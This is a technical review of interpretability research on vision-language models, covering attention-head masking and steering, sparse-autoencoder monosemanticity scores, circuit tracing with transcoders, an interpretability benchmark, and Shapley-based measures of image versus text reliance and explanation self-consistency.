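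The sets found from the last token score close to zero on both necessity tests. The other sets score higher, especially on the grid, where hiding the correct cell from 100 heads has 25–47% of the effect of removing that cell from the picture. The pattern is much the same for comics. The random sets average within 0.004 of zero on both tests.

High attention to the image does not explain the difference. The 100 heads that attend most to image tokens had an NCS of −0.002.

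The effect also depends on which tokens are blocked from attending to the image. For the set with an NCS of 0.126, blocking only the question and option tokens gave 0.140, while blocking only the last token gave 0.000. The model apparently extracts the image information it uses before it reaches the last token.

With steering, by contrast, none of the 12 sets did significantly better than random heads from the same layers, and sets found with referring questions and the last token pushed the answer away from the chosen cell. At this strength, steering forces image information into heads that may never carry it and cuts off their access to text, which probably explains why the random sets had such erratic effects.

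### Why one random set is too few

To compare a set with R random ones, Kadir and Sonntag used a rank p-value:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

Here b is the number of random sets, out of R, that score at least as high as the discovered set. The best steering result had b = 2 and R = 20, so p was 3/21, or about 0.14. With a single random set, p can't fall below 1/2, however much higher the discovered set scores.

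Comparing against a single random set can be very misleading for steering. The layer-matched random sets had CERS values from −0.34 to 0.84, so a discovered set with a score of 0.15 could look excellent or useless depending on which one was drawn. A single draw is less risky for masking because random sets hardly vary. Across 250 random sets, the standard deviation was 0.007, and the two sets found with referring questions and attention from the question's words scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the average.

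Testing 12 rankings also makes a lucky result more likely. To account for this, Kadir and Sonntag applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, which becomes 0.57 after correction, so no ranking could pass. With 250 sets, the lowest is 1/251, which becomes 0.048. They drew 250 sets for only two rankings, and both passed. The other ten could not have passed, so their failure is not evidence against them.

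### What changes for the two earlier claims

The gaze-head result limits what the 83.1% figure implies but does not refute the figure. Gandikota and Bau claimed that their heads can redirect an answer, not that the model needs them. Kadir and Sonntag used a grid of photographs and letter answers instead of comic strips and descriptions. In the original task, random heads redirected only 10–16% of answers at every reported set size from 10 to 200, so a single unlucky draw is unlikely to explain their low rate.

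The new study undermines the wider inference that strong steering identifies a special set of visual heads. On 11 pointing tasks without known shortcuts, the 20 highest-ranked gaze heads had a CERS of 0.139, compared with 0.102 for one random set of heads. The difference is statistically clear for that random set, but another set might have given a different result.

Weaker steering may restore the distinction between the sets found by ranking and random sets. In a pilot with β = 3, the two sets found with referring questions and attention from the question's words had CERS values of 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. The gaze set found with comics scored 0.31, also above all of its random sets, but the one found with photographs did not stand out from its random sets. The pilot used only five random sets per ranking, so p could not fall below 1/6. Even so, the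 pilot results are a strong reason to limit the negative finding to extreme steering.

The evidence for visual retrieval heads is stronger, because masking supports the claim that models need heads of this kind. Park and colleagues got the largest drops when they measured attention from the answer, whereas Kadir and Sonntag got higher necessity scores when they measured it from the question's words. The tasks may explain this difference, since writing the coordinates of a box requires precise location at every step of the answer, unlike choosing a letter.

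Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B. The main necessity result also appeared in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but was much smaller, with NCS values of 0.054 and 0.029. In five other models, head sets found from the question or answer scored higher than a random set, though with only one draw per model. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception for the last token, with an NCS of 0.223 compared with 0.060 for random heads. Several of the converted suites in that comparison had answers that a model could partly guess from the text.

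The November 2026 patching study by Gandikota and colleagues helps explain how heads can redirect an answer without being needed. It replaced only the part of each head's computation that determines what the head searches for, using values from another run, and selected heads by the effect on the answer. Patching a set of 32 heads moved the answer to the other run's panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 published gaze heads and at most about 2% for random heads from the same layers.

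With those 32 heads blocked from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time. Tokens between the shape's name and the answer position had already received information about the letter from the image. Blocking that route as well reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

### Attention as a sign of reliability

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) found almost no correlation between how sharp an attention map is and whether the answer is correct, although people often treat a sharp map as a sign that an answer is trustworthy. The study measured how widely attention spread over the image and how many separate areas it covered in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 items, the correlations of these two measures with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero.

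The answers still depended on the patches that received the most attention. Masking the top 30% of them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. However, a model can depend on information from those patches and misinterpret it.

The two measures record how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right object, so a map focused on the wrong cup would still count as sharp. They also average over all heads, which could hide a signal in a small group of them. Mann and colleagues partly checked for this by selecting the heads that contributed most to the answer, but attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

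Attention maps contain some information about reliability. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 of LLaVA's layers distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.725, while a linear probe on a single hidden state reached 0.956. On POPE, such probes scored above 0.95 for two of the three models, but they were trained on answers already labeled right or wrong.

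## Sparse autoencoders: scoring the features found inside a model

Attention heads and layers are parts of a model's design, and a single one can carry several kinds of information. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for smaller units. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one concept per feature. Unlike supervised probes, SAEs learn without labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each feature responds to and whether it affects the model's answers.

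### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

A neuron here is a single number in one of the model's vectors. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by representing each one as a direction spread over many neurons. A vector of 1,024 numbers allows only 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which causes little confusion as long as each image contains only a few of the concepts.

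An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a vector v into feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation v̂:

z = σ(W_enc(v − b))

v̂ = W_dec z + b

Here σ sets negative values to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far v̂ is from v. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. Without it, a wide autoencoder could copy its input without separating it into meaningful features. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations. An SAE might approximate the vector for a photograph of a red cup as 3 times a "cup" direction plus 2 times a "red" direction, plus a few smaller terms.

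Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on vectors that CLIP's image encoder computed for ImageNet photographs. The SAEs had 1 to 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, up to 65,536, and about 20 features were active per image. Some of the SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the vector on its own.

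### The monosemanticity score

A feature is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. To measure this, Pach and colleagues check whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. They rescale the feature's activations to run from 0 to 1, giving a value a_n for each image n. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns every image into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images n and m. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

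MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. Features that respond to few images would then score close to zero, so the reported scores, which reach 1.00, only fit the weighted average.)

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two photographs of cups and 0.1 on a photograph of a parrot. The similarities are invented.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
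|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 1 and cup 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Cup 1 and parrot | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Cup 2 and parrot | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.746 |

The score is 0.746 / 0.98, or 0.76. If the parrot activated the feature as strongly as the second cup, at 0.8, the score would fall to 0.41.

The next table gives scores for the last layer of CLIP and for Matryoshka SAEs trained on it, using two encoders to compare the images.

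| Units scored | Average, DINOv2 | Best, DINOv2 | Average, CLIP | Best, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAE, same width as the layer | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With DINOv2, even the best raw neuron scores far below the average SAE feature. But the score weights images differently for the two kinds of unit. Most SAE features are exactly zero on most images, so only a few images affect their scores. A raw neuron usually has a positive or negative value on every image, and after rescaling, most images receive a middling weight. Its score is then close to the average similarity between all pairs of images in the collection. This would explain why raw neurons averaged 0.0135 at all five layers tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004.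 A score of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that a neuron's strongest images are unrelated.

A user study gives better evidence that the score measures something people can see. In each of 1,000 questions, crowdworkers saw two grids, each containing the 16 photographs that most activated one neuron or feature, and chose the grid that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three workers agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 93% when they differed by more than 0.8.

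### Writing a love poem about pencils

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features could change what a VLM writes. They trained an SAE on visual features from layer 22 of CLIP and inserted it into LLaVA-1.5 after the image encoder. They then set one feature to a fixed value at every image position, decoded the result and passed it to the unchanged language model. In one test, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a "pencil" feature, the poem began to mention properties of pencils, and eventually little else. When they set a "knife" feature to negative values, LLaVA's description of a photograph left out the knives but still included the strawberries and the cutting board.

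For a broader test, they steered 1,000 features one at a time and asked LLaVA to name the content of the white image in one word. They used CLIP to compare each word with the 16 images that most activated the feature. The average similarity was 0.259 with steering and 0.212 without it. Correct ImageNet class names scored 0.283 against images of their class, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered score and that of a correct name. The 1,000 features were the first in the dictionary and all belong to the smallest nested group of the Matryoshka SAE, so the average may not hold for the other 64,536.

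### When the comparison encoder inflates the score

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, July 2026) showed that the monosemanticity score depends strongly on the encoder that compares the images. Some encoders are anisotropic, meaning their vectors all point in similar directions. On a subset of ImageNet, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP-2 and 0.52 for CLIP. Monosemanticity scores rose in the same order.

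To see why, suppose the cup example used another encoder that turns every similarity s into 0.5 + 0.5s, so that unrelated images score about 0.5. The feature that responds strongly to both cups and parrots would then score 0.71 instead of 0.41, almost as high as the cleaner feature scored with the original encoder. The score for the raw neurons in the earlier table rose in the same way, from 0.01 to 0.48, although the neurons were identical.

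In the user study, the score agreed with the crowdworkers about equally often whether the comparison encoder was CLIP or DINOv2, so an anisotropic encoder can still rank features sensibly. Anisotropy becomes a problem when scores from different encoders are compared. For example, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports monosemanticity scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language at layer 15 of a VLM, and concludes that single-concept features are harder to learn for images. That conclusion is safe only if the encoders used to compute the two scores are about equally anisotropic.

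Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs no outside encoder. They count a feature as active on an image if its activation is above its average in training. Each image then has a set of active features, and the similarity of two images with sets A and B is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one image activates "cup", "handle", "table" and "red", and another activates "cup", "handle", "table" and "spoon", they share three of the five features activated in total, so their similarity is 0.6. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

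This measure scores a feature on whether its images share a context, which is not quite the same as whether it responds to one concept. A feature that responds to both plates and forks could score well because both appear on dining tables, while a feature for the colour red could score badly because red cars, cups and barns have little else in common. The measure also uses the SAE to score its own features, so if the dictionary contains many near-copies of one feature, any two images that activate them will appear more similar.

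To test usefulness, the two researchers trained linear probes to recognise 100 kinds of objects from SAE features. They deleted the features each probe relied on most for a given class and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. For each base model, they correlated the average score of 18 SAEs with the drop in accuracy. For CLIP, the correlation after deleting four features was 0.86 with the new score and 0.65 with the old one. The old score did better for DINOv3 at every number of deletions, and for BLIP-2 at up to eight deletions.

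These correlations are hard to interpret because the SAEs differed in sparsity. An SAE that keeps only 10 active features has to put more information into each one, so deleting a feature will tend to do more damage whether or not it represents a single concept. The test also doesn't show that either score predicts effects on a VLM's answers, because it measured damage to the probe.

### Coherence, reconstruction and causal effect

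An SAE can have coherent features, each responding to a set of similar images, and still reconstruct the model's vectors badly. Pach and colleagues varied K, the number of active features, in SAEs on CLIP's last layer.

| Active features per image (K) | Variation in the vectors captured, R² (%) | Average monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
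| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

The features were most coherent when the SAE captured less than a third of the variation. Even the widest SAEs, with K = 20, captured only 73–79%. The rest could include details that a VLM needs, such as which way an arrow points, and a list of features would not show that they were missing.

Coherent features don't necessarily control the output either. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 features of an SAE trained on CLIP. A program named each feature after its best match in a list of 1,197 concepts, and the strength of that match was the feature's interpretability score. To measure steerability, they activated each feature while LLaVA described a white image in one word, then compared that word with the feature's name. They counted scores above the average for all features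 as high.

| | High steerability (%) | Low steerability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Low interpretability | 25.0 | 36.3 |

Interpretability and steerability were only weakly linked in the features that Kulkarni and colleagues scored. About 49% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 41% of the others. About 19% of all features were high on both measures, compared with the 17.0% expected by chance if the measures were unrelated. Kulkarni and colleagues stress how small the 19% share is, but the link between the measures is more informative because that share depends on the cutoffs they chose.

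*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also describes a gap between interpretability and usefulness for steering in language models. Poor labels may account for some of it. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), SAE features steered a language model as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, once the researchers changed how they labelled the features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses steering to label features. It gives a VLM an empty image, activates a feature in the vision encoder and asks the model what it sees. The label then describes the feature's effect on the output, which may differ from what its activating images have in common.

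As with attention heads, successfully steering a model with a feature doesn't show that the model needs that feature. LLaVA may recognise a pencil in an ordinary photograph without the "pencil" feature.

### Tracing circuits through a VLM

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Feed-forward layers make circuits hard to trace because a feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda address this problem in language models with transcoders. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output through a few active features, so it can replace the layer.

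Anthropic (2025) developed circuit tracing for language models. In February 2026, Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended it to Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They describe their framework as the first for VLMs, although *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) had already examined VLM circuits for images and text.

Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of Gemma's 34 feed-forward layers, with about 164,000 features per layer and at most 48 active at a time. For a given image and prompt, they replaced the layers with the transcoders and froze the attention patterns. The effect of one feature on a later one is then linear:

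A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w is the weight of its connection to the later feature t. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a "Mars" feature, it contributes 0.6. The attribution graph contains all such contributions, from the visual tokens and words to the logits, with extra nodes for the transcoders' errors. The researchers removed weak connections and grouped features with similar roles by hand. Finding what activates about 1,000 features in a graph took 20 hours on an H100 processor.

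In the graphs, features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. A picture of Mars activated features for space shuttles, though it contained none. Shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, Gemma answered "5", and the graph showed a route from the visual tokens through features for hands and the number five. The team found no feature for six and suspects that the vision encoder failed to pass on the number of fingers. The missing feature is weak evidence for this, since the transcoders may not have learned one.

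To check a circuit, the team changed feature activations and observed the output. In one test, Gemma received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". When the team suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from the graph for a picture of Earth, the later features and the answer both changed to Earth. This method resembles activation patching, but it changes chosen features rather than whole hidden states.

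The result is good evidence that these features can change the answer, at least in the version of Gemma that contains the transcoders, where the team ran all its interventions. The team judged the effects by eye and did not report a success rate over many images or a comparison with random features. Because the attention patterns were frozen, the graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that part of the image.

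### A benchmark for interpretability methods

Researchers who study language models can compare such methods on shared tasks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks and covers multiple-choice questions, school science, two-digit arithmetic and sentences in which the model must pick the right name.

The circuit track tests how much of a behaviour survives when only the proposed circuit runs normally and every other component receives its value from a different input. Let m be the gap between the logits of two competing answers. The faithfulness of circuit C is

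f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed one, f is 0.75. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the area between the resulting curve and 1. Zero is best. Random circuits scored 0.68–0.75, while a leading method, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, scored 0.00–0.22.

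The other track tests whether a method can find the features that hold a given variable. In the sum 17 + 25, for example, the model may represent the 1 that it carries to the tens column. Replacing that 1 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

SAE features did no better here than ordinary neurons. For the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, selected SAE features scored 38% on average across layers, compared with 47% for selected neurons and 54% for directions learned from examples of successful swaps. The SAEs were existing general-purpose ones, so better ones might close the gap. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that feed-forward neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Both results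 weaken the assumption that raw neurons are the wrong unit of analysis.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. The only team in the other track used nonlinear functions to find variables. One of its methods raised the average score for identifying a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the same problem that affects large probes.

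The benchmark's tasks and models are all text-only, and no counterpart for VLMs appears to exist as of December 2026. Studies such as the one on Gemma therefore use their own examples and standards of success, which makes it hard to tell whether one method finds better circuits than another. Some materials for a visual version already exist, such as the panel strips Gandikota and colleagues used to study Qwen3-VL.

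## MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP: how much the image and the text each contribute

Shapley values divide the credit for a model's output among the image patches and words in its input. Computing them requires only hiding parts of the input and recording the output, whereas circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders describe what happens inside the model. MM-SHAP adds up the credits to estimate how much the image and the text each contribute. CC-SHAP uses them to check whether a model relies on the same parts of its input when it answers a question and when it explains the answer.

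### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, or players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the players are a photograph of a red cup and the question "What colour is the cup?", and the total is the probability that a model answers "red".

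| Input the model receives | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Question only | 0.15 |
| Image only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Adding the image raises the probability by 0.70 if the question is added first, and by 0.20 if the image is added first. The image's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.45. Adding the question raises the probability by 0.60 after the image or 0.10 before it, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.85.

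Alone, the image would add 0.20 and the question 0.10. The other 0.50 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The Shapley interaction index, covered in the next section, measures such joint effects separately.

With n players, the value of player j is

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of players that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all player orderings in which exactly the players in S come before j. A player that never changes the output gets zero, and two players that always have the same effect get the same value.

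### From patches and words to a share

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) treated each word or piece of a word and each image patch as a player. They hid words by replacing them with a mask token and hid patches by making them black. They cut most images into 16 patches, but used more and smaller patches for longer texts to keep the numbers of text and image players similar.

A typical caption and picture gave about 40 players, which can form about a trillion sets. The researchers therefore estimated the values from 2p + 1 randomly chosen sets for p players, or 81 here. That took 2 to 15 seconds per image-caption pair, depending on the model.

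MM-SHAP then adds up the absolute values for each side and takes the text's share of the total:

Φ_T = Σ |φ_j| over the text, and Φ_I = Σ |φ_j| over the image

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

The image's share, V-SHAP, is the rest. In the cup example, T-SHAP is 0.35 / 0.80, or 44%. Parcalabescu and Frank used absolute values because they wanted to know whether a part of the input affects the output, regardless of direction.

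The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, which gives it two advantages over measuring how far accuracy falls without the image. First, it can detect that a model uses the image even when the model misinterprets it. The answer is then wrong with or without the image, so accuracy doesn't fall. Second, it can detect the image's influence when the caption doesn't match. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject it for a black image, so the photograph seems not to matter if only accuracy is measured.

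### Shares and accuracy on VALSE

Parcalabescu and Frank tested CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, a model that encodes the image and text separately and then combines them in further layers. Each version was fine-tuned for a different task. The table shows the models' results, in percentages, on VALSE and a similar set of captions with one wrong noun. Accuracy is pairwise, and ranges span the lowest to highest results across foil types.

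| Model | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, range | Text share, average | Text share, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.0 | 50–89 | 50.7 | 45–53 |
| LXMERT | 59.6 | 43–87 | 41.9 | 36–52 |
| ALBEF, image search (COCO) | 73.6 | 60–97 | 60.9 | 57–64 |
| ALBEF, image search (Flickr30k) | 72.1 | 56–97 | 60.6 | 59–64 |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 66.0 | 43–97 | 56.0 | 53–59 |
| ALBEF, answering questions | 50.7 | 23–67 | 62.4 | 59–65 |

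Sim and colleagues conclude from their survey that text often dominates in VLMs. As measured by MM-SHAP, however, LXMERT relied more on the image, ALBEF more on the text, and CLIP about equally on both.

Across individual items, the correlation between the shares and accuracy was around 0.02 for most models and types of foil, and rarely reached 0.12. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% on captions with small numbers to 42.6% on the set that penalises a preference for small numbers, but its text share barely moved, from 47.3% to 46.4%.

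Parcalabescu and Frank interpret this stability as evidence that MM-SHAP measures something that accuracy doesn't. The stability also suggests that the shares reveal little about how a model solves an item. The text in VALSE's spatial relations items provides a strong shortcut, yet CLIP's text share on them was 50.9%, almost the same as its average. MM-SHAP therefore can't identify which VALSE scores come from the wording alone.

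Because the shares always add up to 100%, they also don't show how much the input affects the model's output overall. The version of ALBEF trained to answer questions labelled every VALSE caption a mismatch, whether or not the caption was correct, and still received a text share of 62.4%.

The text share also depends on the task. When LXMERT matched captions to COCO photographs, its text share was 35.5% for true captions and 62.8% for unrelated ones. When it answered questions about photographs, the share was 51.5%. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether LXMERT relies more on images or on text, and Parcalabescu and Frank side with images because its text share on VALSE was 41.9%. The score that favoured text measures how much accuracy falls when the image or question is swapped for a random one. But that score came from question answering, where MM-SHAP finds a near-even split, so part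 of the disagreement may reflect different tasks.

### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Models that write text can also explain their answers, either after answering (the post-hoc setting) or by writing out their reasoning first (the chain-of-thought setting). *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP to compare what the answer and the explanation depend on.

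An explanation has many tokens, and each has its own set of Shapley values. CC-SHAP first divides each value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token:

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|

CC-SHAP then averages these ratios over all the tokens in the explanation, and does the same for the answer. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Unlike MM-SHAP, CC-SHAP keeps the signs.

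Suppose a model sees a white cup, answers "white" and explains that the cup in the picture is white. The ratios are invented.

| Part of the input | Answer | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patches showing the cup | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The word "cup" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The word "colour" | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The products of the two columns add up to 0.27, and the squares in each column add up to 0.46, so the score is 0.27 / 0.46, or 0.59. The answer depended mostly on the word "cup", but the explanation depended mostly on the picture.

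Earlier tests edit the input or the reasoning and check what changes. One adds a hint such as "I think the answer is A" and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the model switches to A without mentioning the hint. Others cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace part of it with dots, and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Another rewords the reasoning and counts it as unfaithful if the answer changes.

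Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and eight such tests on 11 language models, and the tests gave conflicting results. When a Llama 2 model judged whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of its explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 always passed the hint test and never passed the test with inserted mistakes, because neither edit changed its answers.

### Text reliance in models that write

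In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) applied both measures to four open 7-billion-parameter VLMs. The table shows results for 100 free-form questions about photographs, which the models answered first and then explained. The last column instead shows an average over the VALSE items and wrong-noun captions, for which the models chose between two captions.

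| Model | Accuracy (%) | Text share, answer (%) | Text share, explanation (%) | CC-SHAP | CC-SHAP, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72 | 87 | 63 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39 | 97 | 69 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61 | 89 | 84 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The text accounted for at least 85% of the contributions to the answers, far more than in CLIP or LXMERT. This doesn't mean that the models answered without the image, because the words of a question also specify the task. Hiding "colour" in "What colour is the cup?" changes the question, so the probability of "red" falls even in a model that gets the colour entirely from the picture. MM-SHAP counts this effect as a text contribution, along with any effect of a language prior. The POPE tests with black pictures showed that LLaVA-1.5, whose design BakLLaVA follows,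 uses images.

The VALSE scores are better evidence that the wording helped. BakLLaVA picked the true caption 83% of the time when it was given both captions together, which let it compare their wording. When it was given one caption at a time, it labeled every caption incorrect and scored 50%. The newer mPLUG-Owl3 scored 88% with both captions and 76% with one at a time.

All four models relied more on the image when explaining than when answering. The increase ranged from 2 points for mPLUG-Owl3 to 28 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would use the image to explain a decision it made with little help from the image. A language prior is one possible reason, but an explanation of a visual answer also tends to describe the scene, which takes more visual detail than a one-word answer.

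The three older models had CC-SHAP scores just below zero on the captions, which means that the contributions to answers and explanations were almost unrelated. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these VLMs are less self-consistent than language models, but the comparison is loose because the language models were tested on text-only tasks. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.43 on free-form questions, well above the 0.13 and 0.15 that two Llama 2 chat models scored on the sentence task.

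The editing tests were even less informative on free-form questions. The three older models all scored 100% when the researchers shortened or corrupted their reasoning and 0% when they reworded it. These scores would be expected if the tests counted every change of wording as a new answer. In one example, BakLLaVA's answer about where a horse was changed from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection" after an edit, and it is unclear whether the two answers mean different things.

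CC-SHAP avoids this problem but is slow. It took about 7 minutes per example on a data-centre graphics card, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models. It also requires output probabilities, which closed models often don't provide.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

A model is self-consistent under CC-SHAP if the same parts of the input drive its answer and its explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. The same words can influence two outputs through different internal processes, and a model trained to imitate explanations could produce a consistent explanation unrelated to how it reached the answer.

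CC-SHAP also doesn't account for the content of the explanation. Suppose a model answers "white" because cups are usually white, and the word "cup" then leads it to write "because the picture shows a white cup". The same word drives both outputs, so the score could be close to 1, but the explanation is false. This failure is realistic, since Asadi and colleagues found that leading models readily describe images that nobody has supplied.

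A high score probably isn't necessary for an explanation to be faithful either. A model might answer "yes" to "Is there a glove?" from a few image patches, then truthfully add that the glove is on the left hand of a player in blue. The explanation depends on patches that the answer didn't, which lowers the score. A low CC-SHAP score is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but weak evidence that it is unfaithful.

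### Masks, absolute values and signed scores

Both measures depend on how researchers hide parts of the input. A black patch still gives the model information, as the fully black pictures did in the POPE tests. A Shapley value calculated with black patches therefore measures the effect of replacing part of the photograph with black, rather than the effect of removing it. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the method to speech recognition from sound and video, acknowledges a similar problem with setting features to zero.

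How researchers divide the input also affects the shares. One of the speech models in *Dr. SHAP-AV* receives 50 audio features per second but 25 video frames. The study grouped the audio features in pairs so that the finer division would not bias the shares towards sound. MM-SHAP adjusts the number of image patches to the length of the text for the same reason.

Because MM-SHAP uses absolute values, it can assign a share to an image that has no overall effect. Suppose one patch raises the probability of the answer by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and the question raises it by 0.4. The two patches cancel out, so the overall rise comes entirely from the question. MM-SHAP still assigns the image 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%.

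Sampling errors have a similar effect. If a patch has no influence, its estimated value will still be slightly positive or slightly negative. These estimates average to zero, but the errors don't cancel when absolute values are summed, so they add more to the total of whichever side has more players. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of sampled sets has very little effect on averages over a dataset, so the bias may be small in practice. Shares for single examples are less certain.

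Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, replace the share with a signed score for language prior bias. Let D measure how far a distribution of answers is from the one the model gives when it receives only the text. The value of a set S of players is

v(S) = D(no players) − D(S)

A positive Shapley value now means that a word or patch pulls the model towards its text-only answer, and a negative value means that it pulls the model away. The final score, LPB, combines the average value of the words, t, with the average value of the image patches, i:

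LPB = t − [ln(1 + e^(−i)) − ln 2]

The bracket is zero when the image has no average effect and grows as the image moves the model away from the text-only answer, which lowers the score. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also keep the answer instructions in place, so only the question and the image receive credit. They hide tokens by blocking attention to them instead of covering them with black patches.

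A small network trained to predict the Shapley values from the model's hidden states was 187 times faster than a standard sampling method.

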